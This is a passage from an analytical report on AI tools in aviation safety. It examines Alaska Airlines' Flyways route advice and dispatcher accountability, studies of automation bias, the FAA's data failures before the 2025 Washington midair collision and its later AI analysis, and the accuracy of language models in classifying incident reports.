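A million gallons is only about 0.13% of the 750 million that Alaska burned each year before the pandemic. An aviation researcher at the International Council on Clean Transportation told Kwon that the reduction was "not huge", but worthwhile because it required so little investment. The saving has also hardly grown. The trial was already saving fuel at a rate of nearly a million gallons a year when the pandemic had sharply reduced flying, and an Alaska vice president expected the total to rise as flying recovered and more dispatchers used the tool. Saleh expected some of the time advantage to shrink once other airlines copied the method, and Delta and United are now customers. Alaska may also have changed how it counts the fuel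 saved.

Alaska's 2026 figure for flying time saved looks doubtful. The airline told Rose that Flyways saves "tens of thousands of hours in the air" as well as the million gallons of fuel. Even 10,000 hours would mean a saving of only 100 gallons per hour of flying avoided, while the FAA's results for SMART work out at about 470 gallons per hour. The hours may be a total for several years, while the fuel figure covers only one. An executive shown both figures should ask whether they cover the same period.

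Alaska's 2025 results are easy to misread for another reason. In *Reducing Carbon Emissions*, Alaska Airlines credits its fuel efficiency programme with saving more than 9.3 million gallons that year, and a company announcement lists measures ranging from taxiing on one engine to AI route tools. Neither document gives the share of the total that came from Flyways.

Managers insist that the tool only advises. Bret Peyton, who runs Alaska's network operations control, told Rose that it took a while to convince dispatchers that Flyways was a decision-making aid, but that they accepted this quickly once they saw results. Saleh told Kwon that the airline had assured the dispatchers' union from the first day that the tool was not meant to remove jobs. Alaska involved the users early, which the controllers' union says the FAA failed to do with SMART. Flyways' developers also spent a lot of time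 in the operations centre.

### Who answers for the release

No scheduled US airline flight may leave without a dispatch release, the document that authorises it. Under Section 121.533, in eCFR's *Subpart T—Flight Operations*, the captain and the dispatcher are jointly responsible for preflight planning, delay and release. eCFR's *Responsibility for dispatch release* allows them to sign only if both believe the flight can be made safely, so either can stop it. A dispatcher may let someone else sign a particular release but may not delegate the authority to dispatch, even to a colleague, so it seems unlikely that a program could take it over.

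After departure, the dispatcher monitors the flight and must cancel or replan it if either the dispatcher or the captain thinks it cannot continue safely as planned. The captain commands the aircraft. In a legal interpretation, the FAA (2010) stated that a dispatcher may not declare an emergency against the captain's judgement, and may do so alone only when the captain cannot be reached. The captain therefore makes the final decision on a new route in flight, often knowing much less than the dispatcher about how that route was produced.

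The first paragraph of Section 121.533 makes the airline itself responsible for operational control, which the FAA defines as authority over "initiating, conducting or terminating a flight". The airline must also tell operations staff about every change in equipment and procedures, and must restrict or suspend flying when it knows of hazardous conditions. Under the rules for charter and other unscheduled flights, the director of operations can delegate the functions of starting, diverting or ending a flight, but not responsibility for them.

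Airline managers therefore answer for the conditions in which a dispatcher checks advice, including the number of flights per desk, the training and any pressure to save fuel. US accident investigators addressed this kind of pressure after Alaska Airlines Flight 261 crashed into the Pacific in January 2000, killing all 88 people on board. They blamed a worn mechanism in the tail, but also looked at how the company's ground staff had supported the crew. An FAA circular on operational control records their advice that airlines should not suggest continuing a flight for the sake of the schedule. A route tool that shows the fuel or minutes lost by rejecting its advice could apply a milder form of the same pressure, even if no manager contacts the dispatcher.

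Section 121.533 does not mention suppliers, so it gives Air Space Intelligence no duty to decide whether a flight should go, whatever the company's contract with Alaska may require.

Other countries divide the work differently. European rules place primary responsibility for operational control on the captain and do not require a licensed dispatcher to share it, according to *Global Standardization of Operational Control in the Era of AI* (2025), a paper submitted to ICAO by IFALDA, the international dispatchers' federation. The federation also describes operations in which one person oversees hundreds of flights a day using automated planning. An airline that copied Alaska's software but not its dispatcher staffing would have a much weaker check on the software's advice.

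### Experiments with bad advice

The experiments closest to Alaska's situation are about 30 years old. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 airline pilots to replan flights that had met problems such as storms. Each pilot used one of three versions of a planning program. In the first, pilots sketched a new route on a map and the computer calculated the consequences, including time and fuel. The second also let them set limits, such as the worst turbulence they would accept, and ask for a route that met them. The third offered a route automatically as soon as the problem appeared. All three let pilots explore alternatives, which gave them a way to discover that a suggested route was poor.

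Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, extended the comparison to 27 dispatchers alongside 30 pilots. They studied cases that the program handled badly, for example because it ignored uncertainty in the weather forecast. People who received a poor suggestion at the start were more likely to choose a poor plan than those who worked out a route themselves. The suggestion affected how they understood the weather as well as which route they preferred. Being able to reject the suggestion did not fully protect these professionals, even though they were doing their own kind of work.

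The timing of the suggestion matters for Flyways. In the 2021 procedure, Alaska's dispatchers chose a route before they saw the computer's, so they had something to compare it with. In Kwon's later account, alerts arrive while the dispatcher is still planning. The difference may only reflect loose description, but an airline could lose much of the benefit of human review by sending an alert 10 minutes earlier, a change that would probably look like a convenience.

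Cockpit studies give some idea of how often people miss errors. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits*, put 25 experienced airline pilots in a simulator and made the automation fail in ways the instruments revealed. On average, the pilots missed about 55% of these failures. The researchers also triggered a false engine-fire message that other engine indications contradicted. All 21 pilots who received it shut down the engine, and two-thirds of them later remembered at least one supporting sign of fire that had not been there. This is a problem for anyone who relies on interviews to find out whether staff check a tool, because people can sincerely remember a check they never made.

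In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave 80 students a simpler flying task, some with an automated aid and others with only the instruments. When the aid failed to flag an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid recommended something that the instruments showed to be wrong, 65% of responses followed it. These percentages don't carry over to an operations centre, because students are not dispatchers and the researchers designed the task to produce such conflicts, but the comparison does show that having the aid made participants worse at noticing what it missed.

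When the same group tested two-person crews in 2000, the crews were as likely as individuals to miss unflagged events and to follow wrong directives. A later experiment with professional aircrews also found that a second crew member did not remove the bias. A dispatcher and a captain may do better because they work in different places and the captain can see the sky ahead. But before departure, the captain mostly works from information the dispatcher supplied.

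In the crew experiment, teaching people about automation bias reduced the number of wrong directives they followed but did not help them notice events the aid had missed. This makes sense because a trained person can examine a wrong recommendation, but nothing on the screen prompts a check if Flyways gives no alert about a storm.

The studies also tested whether accountability makes people more careful. Students whom the experimenters held accountable for accuracy or overall performance made fewer errors. Telling the professional pilots that they would have to answer for their performance made no measurable difference, but pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer mistakes. A memo reminding dispatchers of Section 121.533 may therefore do very little to make them more careful.

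Recent evidence from daily operations is more limited. Cindy Hendrikse, a former air traffic services officer in Johannesburg, surveyed controllers in North America, Europe, New Zealand, the United Arab Emirates and South Africa for a doctorate in aviation law, and summarised the results for allAfrica in August 2026. The main findings included complacency, over-reliance, fading manual skills and extra workload when automation failed. Most respondents said they used workarounds because their systems did not work well together, and Hendrikse links these workarounds to incidents in which aircraft came too close to each other. The article does not give the number of respondents, and a survey cannot measure how many errors people miss. The controllers said they did not trust AI to do their work, but none of them knew how their own operation already used it, and people cannot review a tool's output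 if nobody has told them which output comes from the tool.

### How many errors get past the reviewer

An invented example shows how these findings affect an airline. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations a day, 5 of them wrong, and dispatchers catch 70% of the wrong ones. If N is the number of recommendations, e the share that are wrong and c the share of wrong ones that reviewers catch, the number that get through is

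N × e × (1 − c) = 1,000 × 0.005 × 0.3 = 1.5 a day

or about 550 a year. Most would cost only fuel or time. A few might send an aircraft towards severe weather, where the crew's radar, the fuel reserve and air traffic control would still stand between the mistake and an accident.

Small changes in the assumptions alter the result considerably:

| Situation | Wrong per day | Caught | Get through per day |
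|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5 | 70% | 1.5 |
| Dispatchers pay less attention | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| Dispatchers resist bad advice as often as the 1999 students | 5 | 35% | 3.25 |
| Half the errors come in a rush, when dispatchers catch only 40% | 5 | 55% overall | 2.25 |
| The supplier halves the error rate and dispatchers relax | 2.5 | 40% | 1.5 |

The rush-hour case is probably the most realistic. Storms make both forecasting harder and dispatchers busier, so errors tend to cluster when people have the least time to find them. An airline that measured its catch rate only on quiet days would miss this. The last row shows a risk of buying an upgrade. The tool has improved by half, but the same number of errors reach the aircraft because people trust it more.

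Time also limits what a dispatcher can check. A dispatcher with 20 flights in an eight-hour shift has 24 minutes for each, including all work after take-off. With 200 flights, that falls to under two and a half minutes. Saleh told Popular Science, in *Alaska Airlines is using artificial intelligence to craft flight plans*, that a person would need 30 or 40 minutes to devise one of the tool's routes. Even with 20 flights, then, the dispatcher can check such a route for storms, closed airspace and fuel but cannot rework it from scratch.

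The captain's signature adds a second check. If captains independently caught 70% of the errors dispatchers missed, 0.45 errors a day would remain, but if they relied on the same weather picture as the dispatchers and caught 20%, 1.2 would remain. The crew experiments suggest that managers should not assume the 0.45 figure.

### Why the acceptance rate says little

Executives will often see an acceptance rate, because software can calculate it by counting clicks, without data on which advice was good. Two groups of dispatchers could each accept 900 of the 1,000 recommendations in the earlier example and report the same 90% rate. The first group checks carefully and, on an average day, rejects 3.5 of the 5 wrong routes along with 96.5 sound ones. The second rejects 100 routes more or less at random, so on average it catches only 0.5 wrong routes a day and lets 4.5 through, three times as many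 as the first group.

A low acceptance rate does not prove that dispatchers check carefully, either. During Alaska's trial, dispatchers rejected 68% of the recommendations. If they had picked those at random, they would still have stopped about 68% of any bad routes, close to the 70% in the example. They surely did better than that, but the acceptance rate is not evidence of it. It also does not explain why Saleh's figure of about half was higher than the trial's 32%. The advice may have improved, the dispatchers may have become less careful, or Saleh may have been speaking loosely.

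To evaluate human review, an airline has to compare how often dispatchers reject bad advice with how often they reject good advice. Auditing accepted routes is slow. With 1.5 errors among roughly 900 accepted routes, an auditor who rechecked 30 a day would find one error about every 20 days. It is quicker to put deliberately flawed routes into simulator sessions and count how many the dispatchers catch. Fifty such tests would measure a 70% catch rate to within about 13 percentage points, which is enough to tell it from 40%. Some tests should simulate a busy desk during a storm, and a few should include a hazard that the tool fails to flag.

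### Blame without control

When an error gets through, the reviewer can become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that people may blame an accident on a human operator who had little control over an automated system. The term compares the operator to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Elish's examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of Air France Flight 447, where public attention settled on the operators although the machines had given them confusing information.

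Elish worked from a handful of prominent accidents, so the argument shows that blame can move in this way but not how often it does. An Alaska dispatcher does not fit the description very well, because the dispatcher can reject the route, has other sources of information and, at least in 2021, planned the flight before seeing the tool's suggestion. The person in IFALDA's example, with hundreds of flights a day, fits it much better. The two have similar authority on paper, but only the Alaska dispatcher has time to use it. If management cut staff a few times, citing the tool's good record each time, a dispatcher could move from the first position to the second.

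The pilots' associations have proposed a rule that would prevent this. *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, a joint paper by the European Cockpit Association (ECA) and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA), argues that as long as pilots, controllers and maintenance staff remain accountable for decisions made with AI, they must keep a matching degree of control, understanding and authority. The paper says AI should offer a pilot options, never a fixed outcome, and show how it selected them and how confident it is. The associations also worry that unclear liability could distort decisions, because people may choose whatever is easiest to defend afterwards. A dispatcher might accept a doubtful route because they expect no blame for following the computer, or reject a good one for fear of having to explain it.

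Both associations represent pilots, who have an interest in keeping authority in the cockpit, and part of the associations' position goes further than the principle requires. They consider "black box" systems unsuitable for aircraft, air traffic control and maintenance. Applied strictly, that view could exclude many learned models whose results people can test without tracing every step. The principle also needs adjusting for accountable executives, who cannot approve each route. They need the power to set staffing, demand tests and switch the tool off, because that authority matches their accountability.

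In dispatch, Flyways meets part of the principle, since dispatchers choose the route and can plan without the tool. Whether they understand its advice is less certain, because they can see that a route saves seven minutes without knowing how reliable the model's prediction of a nearby storm is. Asking for a reason after each rejection helps improve the model, but it also makes rejecting a route slightly more work than accepting one. An airline could balance this by also asking for reasons after a random sample of acceptances.

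One objection to both arguments is that trained reviewers do catch errors, and good evidence supports it. Training reduced one kind of mistake in the experiments, and pilots who felt accountable checked more. IFALDA calls the shared control of captain and dispatcher in the United States and Canada "highly effective", although it offers no figures. If reviewers can stop a bad route, it is fair to expect them to try, and calling every blamed operator a crumple zone would excuse carelessness. But their success depends on conditions that managers control. An airline that cites its dispatchers as the safeguard should be able to show how many errors they catch at the workload it gives them. Without that evidence, it would be unfair to blame a dispatcher for missing an error that most colleagues in the same position would also have missed.

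After an accident, investigators would quickly find the two signatures on the release. They would have more trouble establishing what Flyways had displayed, how long the dispatcher looked at it and how many other flights needed attention at the time. The pilots' associations ask for systems that can reliably reconstruct what an operator saw. Such a record would show whether the dispatcher had been careful and what workload the airline's managers had considered acceptable.

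## The Washington collision: warnings in the data and the AI analysis that followed

At 8:48 p.m. on 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Reagan National Airport in Washington. All 67 people aboard died. AI played no part in the accident, but the FAA used it afterwards to look for other airports with the same danger. The agency had held evidence of the danger at Reagan National for years without acting on it, so the case is a good test of what better analysis can do for such an organisation.

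The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, reconstructed the flights in *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). The jet, operated by PSA Airlines, was turning to land on runway 33. The helicopter was following Route 4, a charted path along the river with a maximum altitude of 200 feet beside the airport. At that altitude over the east bank, a helicopter would pass about 75 feet below an aircraft on a normal approach to runway 33. The controller told the helicopter crew about the jet. The crew replied that they had it in sight and asked for visual separation, in which pilots keep clear of other traffic by eye. The controller approved the request. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

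NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the FAA first in its statement of probable cause. The agency had put a helicopter route close to a runway approach, failed to review its routes and data regularly, and failed to act on recommendations to reduce the risk. The board also blamed the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear, the workload in the tower, and the Army's failure to make pilots aware of how inaccurate their altimeters could be.

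### What the FAA had recorded

Soon after the accident, investigators received a count of close encounters from the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS), through which the FAA, airlines and other organisations pool safety data. Between October 2021 and December 2024, helicopters and airliners near Reagan National came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times, or about 13 times a day. In 85 of these encounters, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The airport had 944,179 commercial operations in that period, so roughly one in 11,000 involved an encounter this close.

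Many of the 15,214 encounters may have been routine. The count comes from radar, which cannot show whether the pilots were watching each other, and a mile can be plenty of room in good visibility. The 85 are much harder to dismiss, but that number depends on the distances the analyst chooses, since 210 encounters were within 600 feet horizontally and 400 feet vertically. The FAA had no standard definition of a close encounter, and Price (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, told the board that successive estimates had conflicted.

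ASIAS was one of several places where evidence had collected:

| Record | Who could use it | What it contained for the Reagan National area |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential reports by pilots | Airlines and ASIAS | 85 close calls with helicopters in 16,116 reports, 2020 to 2024 (a different 85 from the radar count) |
| Confidential reports by controllers | FAA air traffic staff and ASIAS | 26 close calls in 520 reports, 2011 to 2023 |
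| Mandatory reports by controllers | FAA air traffic staff and ASIAS | 90 close calls in 172,518 reports, 2013 to 2024 |
| ARIA, which screens radar data for risky encounters | FAA air traffic staff and ASIAS | 874 encounters of all kinds flagged for review, June 2022 to May 2025 |
| PDARS, radar data used mainly to study efficiency | FAA air traffic staff | 348 encounters within 500 feet on two helicopter routes, 2018 to early 2025 |
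| Army near-miss reports | The Army | None |

PSA Airlines had an SMS and belonged to ASIAS, but it could not see the ARIA or PDARS data, and its own reviews never identified a raised risk of collision with helicopters. The Army did not take part in ASIAS and did not analyse flight data from its helicopters for safety. If it had, it might have noticed that crews often flew too high. In the 13 months to January 2025, 260 of 523 helicopter flights on the stretch of Route 4 where the collision happened exceeded the altitude limit at least once. Defense Department policy required the Army to monitor flight data, but an Army official testified that the department had declined to pay for it. At an airline, Part 5 would have given the accountable executive control of the money for this monitoring.

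The records were also thinnest near the runways, where the danger was greatest. Airliners carry a collision avoidance system that instructs pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close, but it suppresses these instructions below about 900 feet. ASIAS had used them to identify some risk around bridges north and south of the airport, but this measure provided no data closer to the runways. The system still gives milder warnings at low altitude, but about half of the commercial aircraft using Reagan National did not record them for analysis.

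### Why each event looked acceptable

The FAA designed ARIA to find risk, but staff in its Air Traffic Organization reviewed the flagged encounters one at a time and asked mainly whether anyone had broken a rule. That was a poor test of risk under visual separation, because a very close pass could comply with the rules if the helicopter crew had reported the airliner in sight and the controller had approved. Reviewers could therefore judge every case correctly without asking why close passes kept happening over the same part of the river.

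The reviewers classified none of the 874 flagged encounters as a near mid-air collision, although pilots and controllers reported several close calls in the same period. Homendy's *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* gave Congress the board's full analysis, which describes these reviews as subjective. Reviewers did not normally look up voluntary reports of the same event, and one FAA manager acknowledged that two reviewers might judge the chance of a collision differently. "The pattern was missed," Price told the board at a meeting covered by the Washington Examiner's *NTSB* (2026).

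The FAA compared airports by pooling all the traffic at each one. On that measure Reagan National looked better than average, with 13.9 climb-or-descend orders per 10,000 flights against 21.7 nationally. But pooling can hide a cluster of orders in one place. Suppose one airport has 200 orders a year scattered across its airspace, and another has 140, of which 40 come from the same half mile of river. A safety team that ranked airports by total would go to the first, even though the second has the problem that moving a route could fix.

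Several administrative decisions that would not have looked dangerous at the time also reduced the evidence. In 2021 the FAA stopped updating its public database of near mid-air collisions because of a software change. In 2022 it introduced a review process that combined individual events with wider trends, then withdrew it for revision after three months. In 2023 Reagan National's tower stopped requiring supervisors to log when and why they gave one controller both helicopters and airliners to handle, which was the arrangement on the night of the accident.

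### Warnings from the tower

Controllers at Reagan National had identified the problem without any of this analysis. In 2013 an airliner came within 200 feet of a helicopter and had to abort its landing, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation*. Controllers formed a working group, which proposed moving or removing the part of Route 4 beside the airport. Members told investigators that higher management never explained why it did not adopt the proposal. The group also asked the FAA to mark "hotspots" on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused because its charts used that term for places on the ground where aircraft might collide. Tower staff had identified one hotspot where the two aircraft later collided.

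Rejecting these proposals meant accepting the risk, but nobody had to sign for it. The Air Traffic Organization's manual requires a signature when somebody changes the system, and keeping Route 4 was not a change. The organisation can also start a risk assessment for an existing safety problem, but only if managers agree that the problem exists.

Some staff were afraid to press their safety concerns. A former quality control specialist, who analysed safety data at the tower from 2018 to early 2022, contacted the NTSB after she retired. She said that aircraft often came closer together than the rules allowed, that most of these events went unreported, and that managers discouraged reports because they made the tower "look bad". She said she faced retaliation after repeatedly raising her concerns, and eventually moved to another job. This is one person's account, but investigators also met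 staff who would speak only because they had retired or soon would. During the public hearing, the NTSB separated FAA managers from subordinates because it worried that the managers' presence was influencing the answers. FedScoop's *FAA, DOD data silos were partly to blame for last year's DCA crash* reported that Homendy later told senators retaliation had occurred even though everyone at the hearing had promised to refrain from it.

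However, controllers filed about 40 confidential reports a year and told investigators that they felt comfortable doing so, and the tower's operations manager called its safety culture "robust". Both accounts can be true, because a confidential report protects the person who files it from discipline, but someone who keeps raising the same problem with the same manager has no such protection.

After the accident, the FAA reassigned the tower's managers. The NTSB thought this was inconsistent with the FAA's own description of a good safety culture, in which people learn from failures without fear of punishment. If the specialist's account is right, managers at the tower bore some responsibility. But the officials who failed to adopt the route changes worked above the tower, and reassigning the local managers did not establish who those officials were or why they made that decision.

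### What the NTSB recommended

The board made 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA. Those on safety data and management included:

- The FAA should define a close encounter objectively and publish a database of them. It should also tell pilots and operators promptly when their aircraft have been involved in a near collision or have set off another aircraft's collision alert.
- The Transportation Department should convene an independent panel to review the safety culture of the Air Traffic Organization.
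- The department's Inspector General should audit safety management and data sharing at every air traffic control facility and publish the results. The FAA should then make sure that each facility works with outside operators.
- The Army should monitor flight data from its helicopters, find out why pilots rarely file safety reports, and give flight safety its own staff and budget, separate from workplace safety.

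Telling operators about their own close calls may be the easiest of these. Helicopter crews often did not know that they had triggered an alert in an airliner. When one operator learned of this, it changed its procedures to reduce the risk. It already had the authority to do so and had lacked only the information. FAA rules require airlines to report hazards to whoever can address them, but the agency's guidance for its own air traffic branch did not require it to do the same for outsiders.

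The NTSB cannot force the FAA to follow its recommendations. In 2016 it asked the agency to use two earlier mid-air collisions as examples in controller training. The FAA replied that it already taught controllers to manage threats and errors, and that every controller had completed the course by the end of 2017. The board judged this response unacceptable and closed the recommendation in 2023. After the Washington collision, none of the Reagan National controllers whom investigators interviewed recognised the term "threat and error management". An executive who saw only the completion figure would have believed the training had worked.

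In February 2026, Homendy told senators that the FAA was starting to evaluate its data but still lacked a simple definition of a close call. In May, the FAA (2026) said that it had addressed several recommendations, expected to address several more by the end of the year, and was still considering the rest.

### What the FAA found with AI

The FAA restricted helicopters around Reagan National on 31 January 2025, two days after the collision, and removed the dangerous part of Route 4 from its charts in March. It did not need AI for either decision. In February, it began using AI to look for similar places elsewhere. The FAA's *Rotorcraft Safety Roundtable Media Readout* (2025), published that April, describes the agency's use of machine learning and language models to scan incident reports and search other data for themes and areas of risk.

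The FAA has linked three sets of changes to this work. Its Administrator, Bedford, described the national set in Senate testimony titled *FAA Response to the NTSB Final Report on the DCA Accident*.

| | Las Vegas | Burbank and Van Nuys | Busy airports nationwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Agreements told helicopter operators to avoid flight corridors but did not define their limits. Controllers did not warn returning tour helicopters and airliners about each other | Aircraft in the Van Nuys traffic pattern conflicted with arrivals at Burbank, less than 10 miles away | Controllers relied on visual separation where it was not enough to prevent collisions |
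| Decision | Controllers took direct control of the helicopters and issued more traffic warnings | The FAA lowered the Van Nuys pattern by 200 feet, first as a trial and permanently from 5 January 2026 | In March 2026 the FAA suspended visual separation between helicopters and aeroplanes. Controllers now keep them apart by set distances on radar |
| Owner | FAA, with no official named | FAA, with no official named | FAA. Bedford defended the decision in the Senate |
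| Measured effect | 30% fewer "proximity events" in three weeks | Fewer collision alerts for Burbank arrivals, with no figure given | None given in the testimony |
| Part played by AI | Searched reports and other data in the wider review | Helped identify hotspots, with this area a main focus | Helped evaluate airports across the country |

The Las Vegas figure is for proximity events, not cockpit collision alerts. The FAA defined these events as close encounters with a raised risk of collision, even when everyone follows the rules. Counting them addresses a better question than the one the agency's reviewers had been asking about Reagan National. But three weeks is a short time, and the agency gave a percentage without the counts behind it. If events fell from 20 to 14, chance alone would produce a drop at least that large about one time in five, but it would very rarely produce a fall from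 200 to 140. Even with the larger counts, fewer tour flights could have contributed, and an airport chosen because its recent figures were bad will often improve somewhat anyway.

The FAA's statement also leaves unclear how much of the Las Vegas work AI did. The agency mentioned its machine learning tools and then reported what "our analysis" had found. A person could have found the vague agreements by reading them, and the missing warnings by listening to the radio for a day. AI may have been most useful for identifying which airport to visit.

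At Van Nuys, the FAA tried the change before making it permanent, which is more careful. Collision alerts are also a sensible way to judge the change, because the extra 200 feet was supposed to prevent them. However, the agency called the data preliminary in the same statement that announced the permanent change, and it gave no numbers or dates for the comparison. It should also check whether the lower pattern has created conflicts with other traffic instead.

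The suspension of visual separation is by far the largest of these decisions, and AI's contribution to it is the hardest to isolate. Bedford told senators that "advanced data analysis and AI-enabled tools" had revealed a structural reliance on visual separation. The NTSB had already concluded from its own investigation that this reliance created an unacceptable risk around Reagan National and that the limits of human sight applied everywhere. The board had recommended better training, and the FAA went further by suspending the practice. The AI analysis may have shown how widespread the problem was, which would matter for a national decision. A proper evaluation would count close encounters before and after March 2026 and examine controllers' workload and delays to helicopters, including air ambulances.

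In April 2025 the FAA published a related safety analysis of airports with charted helicopter routes. The agency left out Reagan National, promising to study it separately. In January 2026 it told the NTSB that it had analysed helicopter operations there in depth, but the NTSB had still not received that analysis when it finished its report.

### Would AI have prevented the collision?

The best argument that AI would have caught the warnings before the collision is the amount of data. Controllers filed 172,518 mandatory reports related to Reagan National's airspace in 11 years, about 43 a day. Only 90 described close calls between helicopters and aeroplanes, or about one every six weeks, so someone reading the reports in order could easily have forgotten one close call before reaching the next. ASIAS also held hundreds of thousands of voluntary reports and radar data from more than 120 million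 flights. Software that groups reports by place and meaning is well suited to this problem. After the accident, the FAA ran an AI model over the 90 reports, and the themes it identified included evasive manoeuvres around runway 33.

But by that stage somebody had already separated the 90 from the other 172,428. An ordinary database search for helicopters near the airport could have done that years earlier. Analysts also counted the 15,214 close encounters from radar tracks soon after the accident. ARIA was already running and had reduced the volume to about 24 encounters a month, few enough for one person to read carefully. The difficulty at that point was what the reviewers were looking for. The controllers' working group had identified the danger from experience.

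NTSB staff also read 13 reports from a separate confidential system run by NASA. Like the AI model, they identified runway 33 and poor communication as themes. They also identified two problems that the model's summary did not list as themes: one controller working both positions, and helicopters flying above their limits. The staff and the model read different reports, so this is not a fair comparison between people and software, but a manager could act more directly on the two additional themes. For that reason, and because language models make mistakes in sorting reports, it would be sensible to have experienced staff read a sample of whatever a model summarises.

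Gaps in the data would also have limited what AI could find. It could not have analysed collision alerts that the equipment suppressed, Army flight data that nobody collected or events that staff were afraid to report. A model that relied heavily on alert rates might have ranked Reagan National in the middle of the list, as the FAA's own figures did, at 114th out of 257 airports.

AI could still have made action more likely. Managers may find it easier to ignore a proposal from one tower than a national analysis that ranks the same stretch of river first. The tools may also be more valuable at airports where no local group has reported a danger. But a warning about Route 4 would have reached the same organisation that had failed to act on the controllers' proposals, and nothing in the record suggests that it would have had to respond differently. Bedford has accepted much of this, telling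 senators that the problem was "not a lack of data" but a failure to turn data into action.

### Who had to act on a finding

An FAA order made regional directors responsible for approving helicopter routes and reviewing the charts every year. The NTSB concluded that these reviews would have been an opportunity to notice how close Route 4 was to the runway 33 approach, but the FAA could not produce records of them for the Washington area. Apparently nobody checked whether the directors had carried out this duty. An accountable executive needs both an assigned duty and someone who checks that it is carried out, because a duty that can lapse for years unnoticed gives very little protection.

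Bedford has since created a safety management office that reports directly to him. It is meant to bring together hazard identification, risk analysis and the tracking of corrective action across the FAA, which should make it harder for findings to get lost between departments. However, the office will depend on officials elsewhere to change routes, staffing and procedures, so each finding has to reach a named person with the authority to act on it.

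For the controllers' proposal on Route 4, that would have meant sending the regional director the proposal, the radar data and reports for that part of the river, and a deadline for a decision. The director could have moved the route, restricted it when aircraft were using runway 33, or left it alone. Leaving it alone would have required written reasons, a signature accepting the remaining risk and a reply to the controllers. The director would also have set a measure, such as the number of encounters within 500 feet, and a date to review it. If the number had not fallen by then, the decision would have gone to someone more senior.

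Assessing hotspots takes time, and AI will increase the work. If a tool identifies 20 hotspots a month and the responsible officials can properly assess only five, the organisation will accumulate 15 unresolved warnings every month. Its leaders would need to provide more staff, restrict some operations until the assessments are complete, or explain after an accident why a documented warning had not been assessed.

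## Language models in the safety department: error rates and safeguards

After the Washington collision, the FAA used language models to search incident reports for signs of danger at other airports. Safety departments can use them on reports from their own staff. A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict which words come next, which lets it follow instructions such as "summarise this report" or "list the causes". Its mistakes don't directly alter a flight, but they can hide a warning, and a department that uses a model because it has more reports than it can read may have nobody who would notice.

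### One report in five steps

Suppose a first officer dictates a safety report into her phone after a difficult landing. Air traffic control changed the runway late, and the crew were still reprogramming the flight computer when they should have been slowing down. At 1,000 feet the approach wasn't stable, meaning the aircraft's speed or rate of descent was outside the airline's limits. Company rules required the crew to abandon the approach, but the captain continued. The first officer adds that this was her fourth early start in a row and that she was too tired to object.

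The airline's software handles the report in five steps, and an error can enter at any of them:

| Step | Possible error | Why nobody notices |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing the recording | "Wasn't stable" becomes "was stable" | The sentence still makes sense |
| Classifying the report | The model labels the runway change and the approach but not the fatigue | Every label it did assign is correct |
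| Summarising it | "The approach became unstable because the first officer did not speak up" | The summary mentions the right facts but reverses their order |
| Finding similar events | The search returns other landings on that runway but no reports from tired crews | Analysts can't see what a search has missed |
| Drafting a risk assessment | The draft rates the risk as low and proposes refresher training | It agrees with the output of the first four steps |

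In the fourth step, the software converts each report into a list of numbers, so that reports with similar meanings have similar lists, and returns the closest matches. If the search starts from a summary that omits fatigue, it will probably find reports unrelated to fatigue. The airline may then send the first officer on a course and leave the roster unchanged.

Errors also accumulate across steps. If each of the five steps handled 95% of reports correctly, and errors were independent between steps, only 77% of reports (0.95^5) would get through without a mistake. An airline with 1,000 reports a year would have about 230 with at least one error, some trivial and some as serious as a missing "not".

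### How models have scored on real reports

Researchers sorted aviation reports by computer before language models could follow instructions. Early programs grouped reports by words that tended to occur together, and later ones learned fixed categories from labelled examples. In 2024 the FAA's *Leveraging Generative Pre-Trained Large Language Models to Support Data-Informed Safety Decision Making* described a prototype that extracted events from written reports for use in risk models. More recent evaluations test whether a model can identify everything that contributed to an event and determine what caused what.

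Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2025), in *Improving Aviation Safety Analysis*, tested models on 100 NTSB accident narratives from general aviation, which includes most private flying. For each accident, the models chose from ten codes for human factors, such as decision errors, poor teamwork and inadequate training. The researchers compared the answers with the codes in an existing labelled dataset. They also trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, for this task.

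| Model | All codes right | At least one right | Share of assigned codes that were right | Share of correct codes found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 7% | 88% | 36% | 84% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 12% | 83% | 46% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 4% | 74% | 34% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after training | 18% | 88% | 52% | 69% |

(For GPT-5-mini and Gemini, the last column follows from the other published scores.)

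A supplier could truthfully advertise GPT-5-mini's result as 88% or as 7%. The paper favours the trained Llama model, which got the full set of codes right most often. A safety department looking for hidden hazards might still prefer GPT-5-mini, because it missed only 16% of the correct codes, while the trained model missed 31%. But nearly two-thirds of the codes GPT-5-mini assigned were wrong. An analyst who reads each report can remove the wrong codes, but if a manager plots them on a trend chart, it will show problems that don't exist.

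The test left out codes for supervision and organisational influences because these rarely feature in accidents involving private flights. At an airline, those codes would cover the first officer's roster, the part of her report that an accountable executive has the most power to change.

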